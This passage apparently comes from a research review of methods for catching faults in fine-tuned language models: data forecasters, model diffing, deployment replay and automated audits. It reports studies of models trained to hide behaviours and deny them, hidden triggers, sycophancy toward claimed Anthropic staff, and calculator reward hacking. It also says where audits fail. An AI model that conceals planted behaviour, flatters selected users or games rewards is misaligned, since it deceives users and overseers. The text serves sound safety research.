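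Their best forecaster uses an AI agent that reads a sample of the training examples and reports any harmful patterns. A second step scores how coherently the data push towards the fault and how broadly they push towards bad behaviour. A logistic regression combines these scores with how often the fault appeared in earlier experiments and how common it already is in the model. On new datasets and stronger models, the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models given only the data and the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

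The forecaster's accuracy was 69.7% on a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers. In the original test set, about 22% of the answers were yes. If the forecaster were equally accurate on yes and no cases, then in every 100 original cases it would catch 15 of the 22 real increases and raise 24 false alarms. That may be accurate enough for choosing which datasets to inspect, but not for deciding which ones to reject.

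Filtering the data with the forecaster's help gave mixed results. On ordinary chat data, it led to the smallest increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers in three of four models and tied for the smallest in the fourth. In an automated audit with open-ended conversations, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise. The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

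These forecasts are about whether a fault will become more common, so the correct forecast for a fault that stays as common as before is "no". Even if every forecast were right, a team would still need to count the faults that remain after training.

### Comparing the two models

*Model diffing* compares a model before and after training to find what changed, and the team doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and subtracts the old logits from the new ones. It lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour the token "cake" even in unrelated text.

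In a model with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of those biases. The method also worked when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text, a mix that weakened an earlier technique based on the models' internal activations. It needs only the models' output logits, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

Model diffing is poorly suited to finding surviving errors because it shows what has changed. After one step of SFT in the Australian example, Canberra's logit has risen and Sydney's has fallen. The comparison would put Canberra at the top of the list, although Sydney is still the greedy answer. If training didn't change the logits for a question, the comparison would show nothing for that question.

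The method is more useful for errors that training creates, strengthens or brings back. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that the method could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, though this is speculation.

Simpler comparisons may work about as well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model describes behavioural differences in words. It compared them with a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into interpretable features. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well as the autoencoder method and usually described differences at a more general level.

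Nobody can yet rank all these methods, because researchers score them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives an example. A method that monitors directions in the changed weights stopped up to 100% of requests containing a hidden trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Its developers counted individual requests, while the developers of the activation-based technique had a language model grade descriptions of what each model had learned.

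### Replaying real conversations

A probe set covers only the prompts somebody thought to include. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw prompts from real use instead. They take anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then estimates how often each fault occurs.

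For faults whose real frequency changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused bad behaviour before. Those prompts are the right ones for counting the errors that survived training, but they are a poor guide to how common a fault will be across all conversations. A team therefore needs both kinds of test.

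The replay's predictions of how common each fault would be in GPT-5.4 were not clearly better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of 20 faults, and the overall test showed no advantage. One reason is that many faults were about equally common in both models. This suggests that faults often persist from one version to the next, although it doesn't show whether the same prompts trigger them.

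The replay's prediction was furthest off for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behave.

Finding rare faults also requires very large samples. If a fault occurs in 3 of every 100,000 responses, a team must replay about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and the grader must then detect it. The same grader marked both the simulated and the real conversations, so any fault it misses would be absent from both counts, and the prediction would still look accurate.

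Outside researchers can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a modest improvement.

### Automated audits

An AI agent can also search for faults by questioning the model and following up on anything suspicious. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was correct.

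| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper model that starts many texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The agent's success rate varied widely with the model's training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then been trained with explicit penalties for confessing.

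Petri lowered the overall success rate but helped with sycophancy. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. On models that cared strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. The agent relied too heavily on the summaries and explored less on its own. It also misread some of them, such as by mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy.

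These rates may not match those for errors left over from ordinary training. Nobody trains a model to conceal such errors, which should make them easier to find, but the planted behaviours came from narrow training that may leave clearer traces. The agent was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Since every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often an audit would report a fault in a model that has none.

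A fixed set of prompts can easily miss a fault, as happened with one of the hidden behaviours. Some models gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two such models. A team can add these prompts to its probe set and check whether the fault survives the next round of training.
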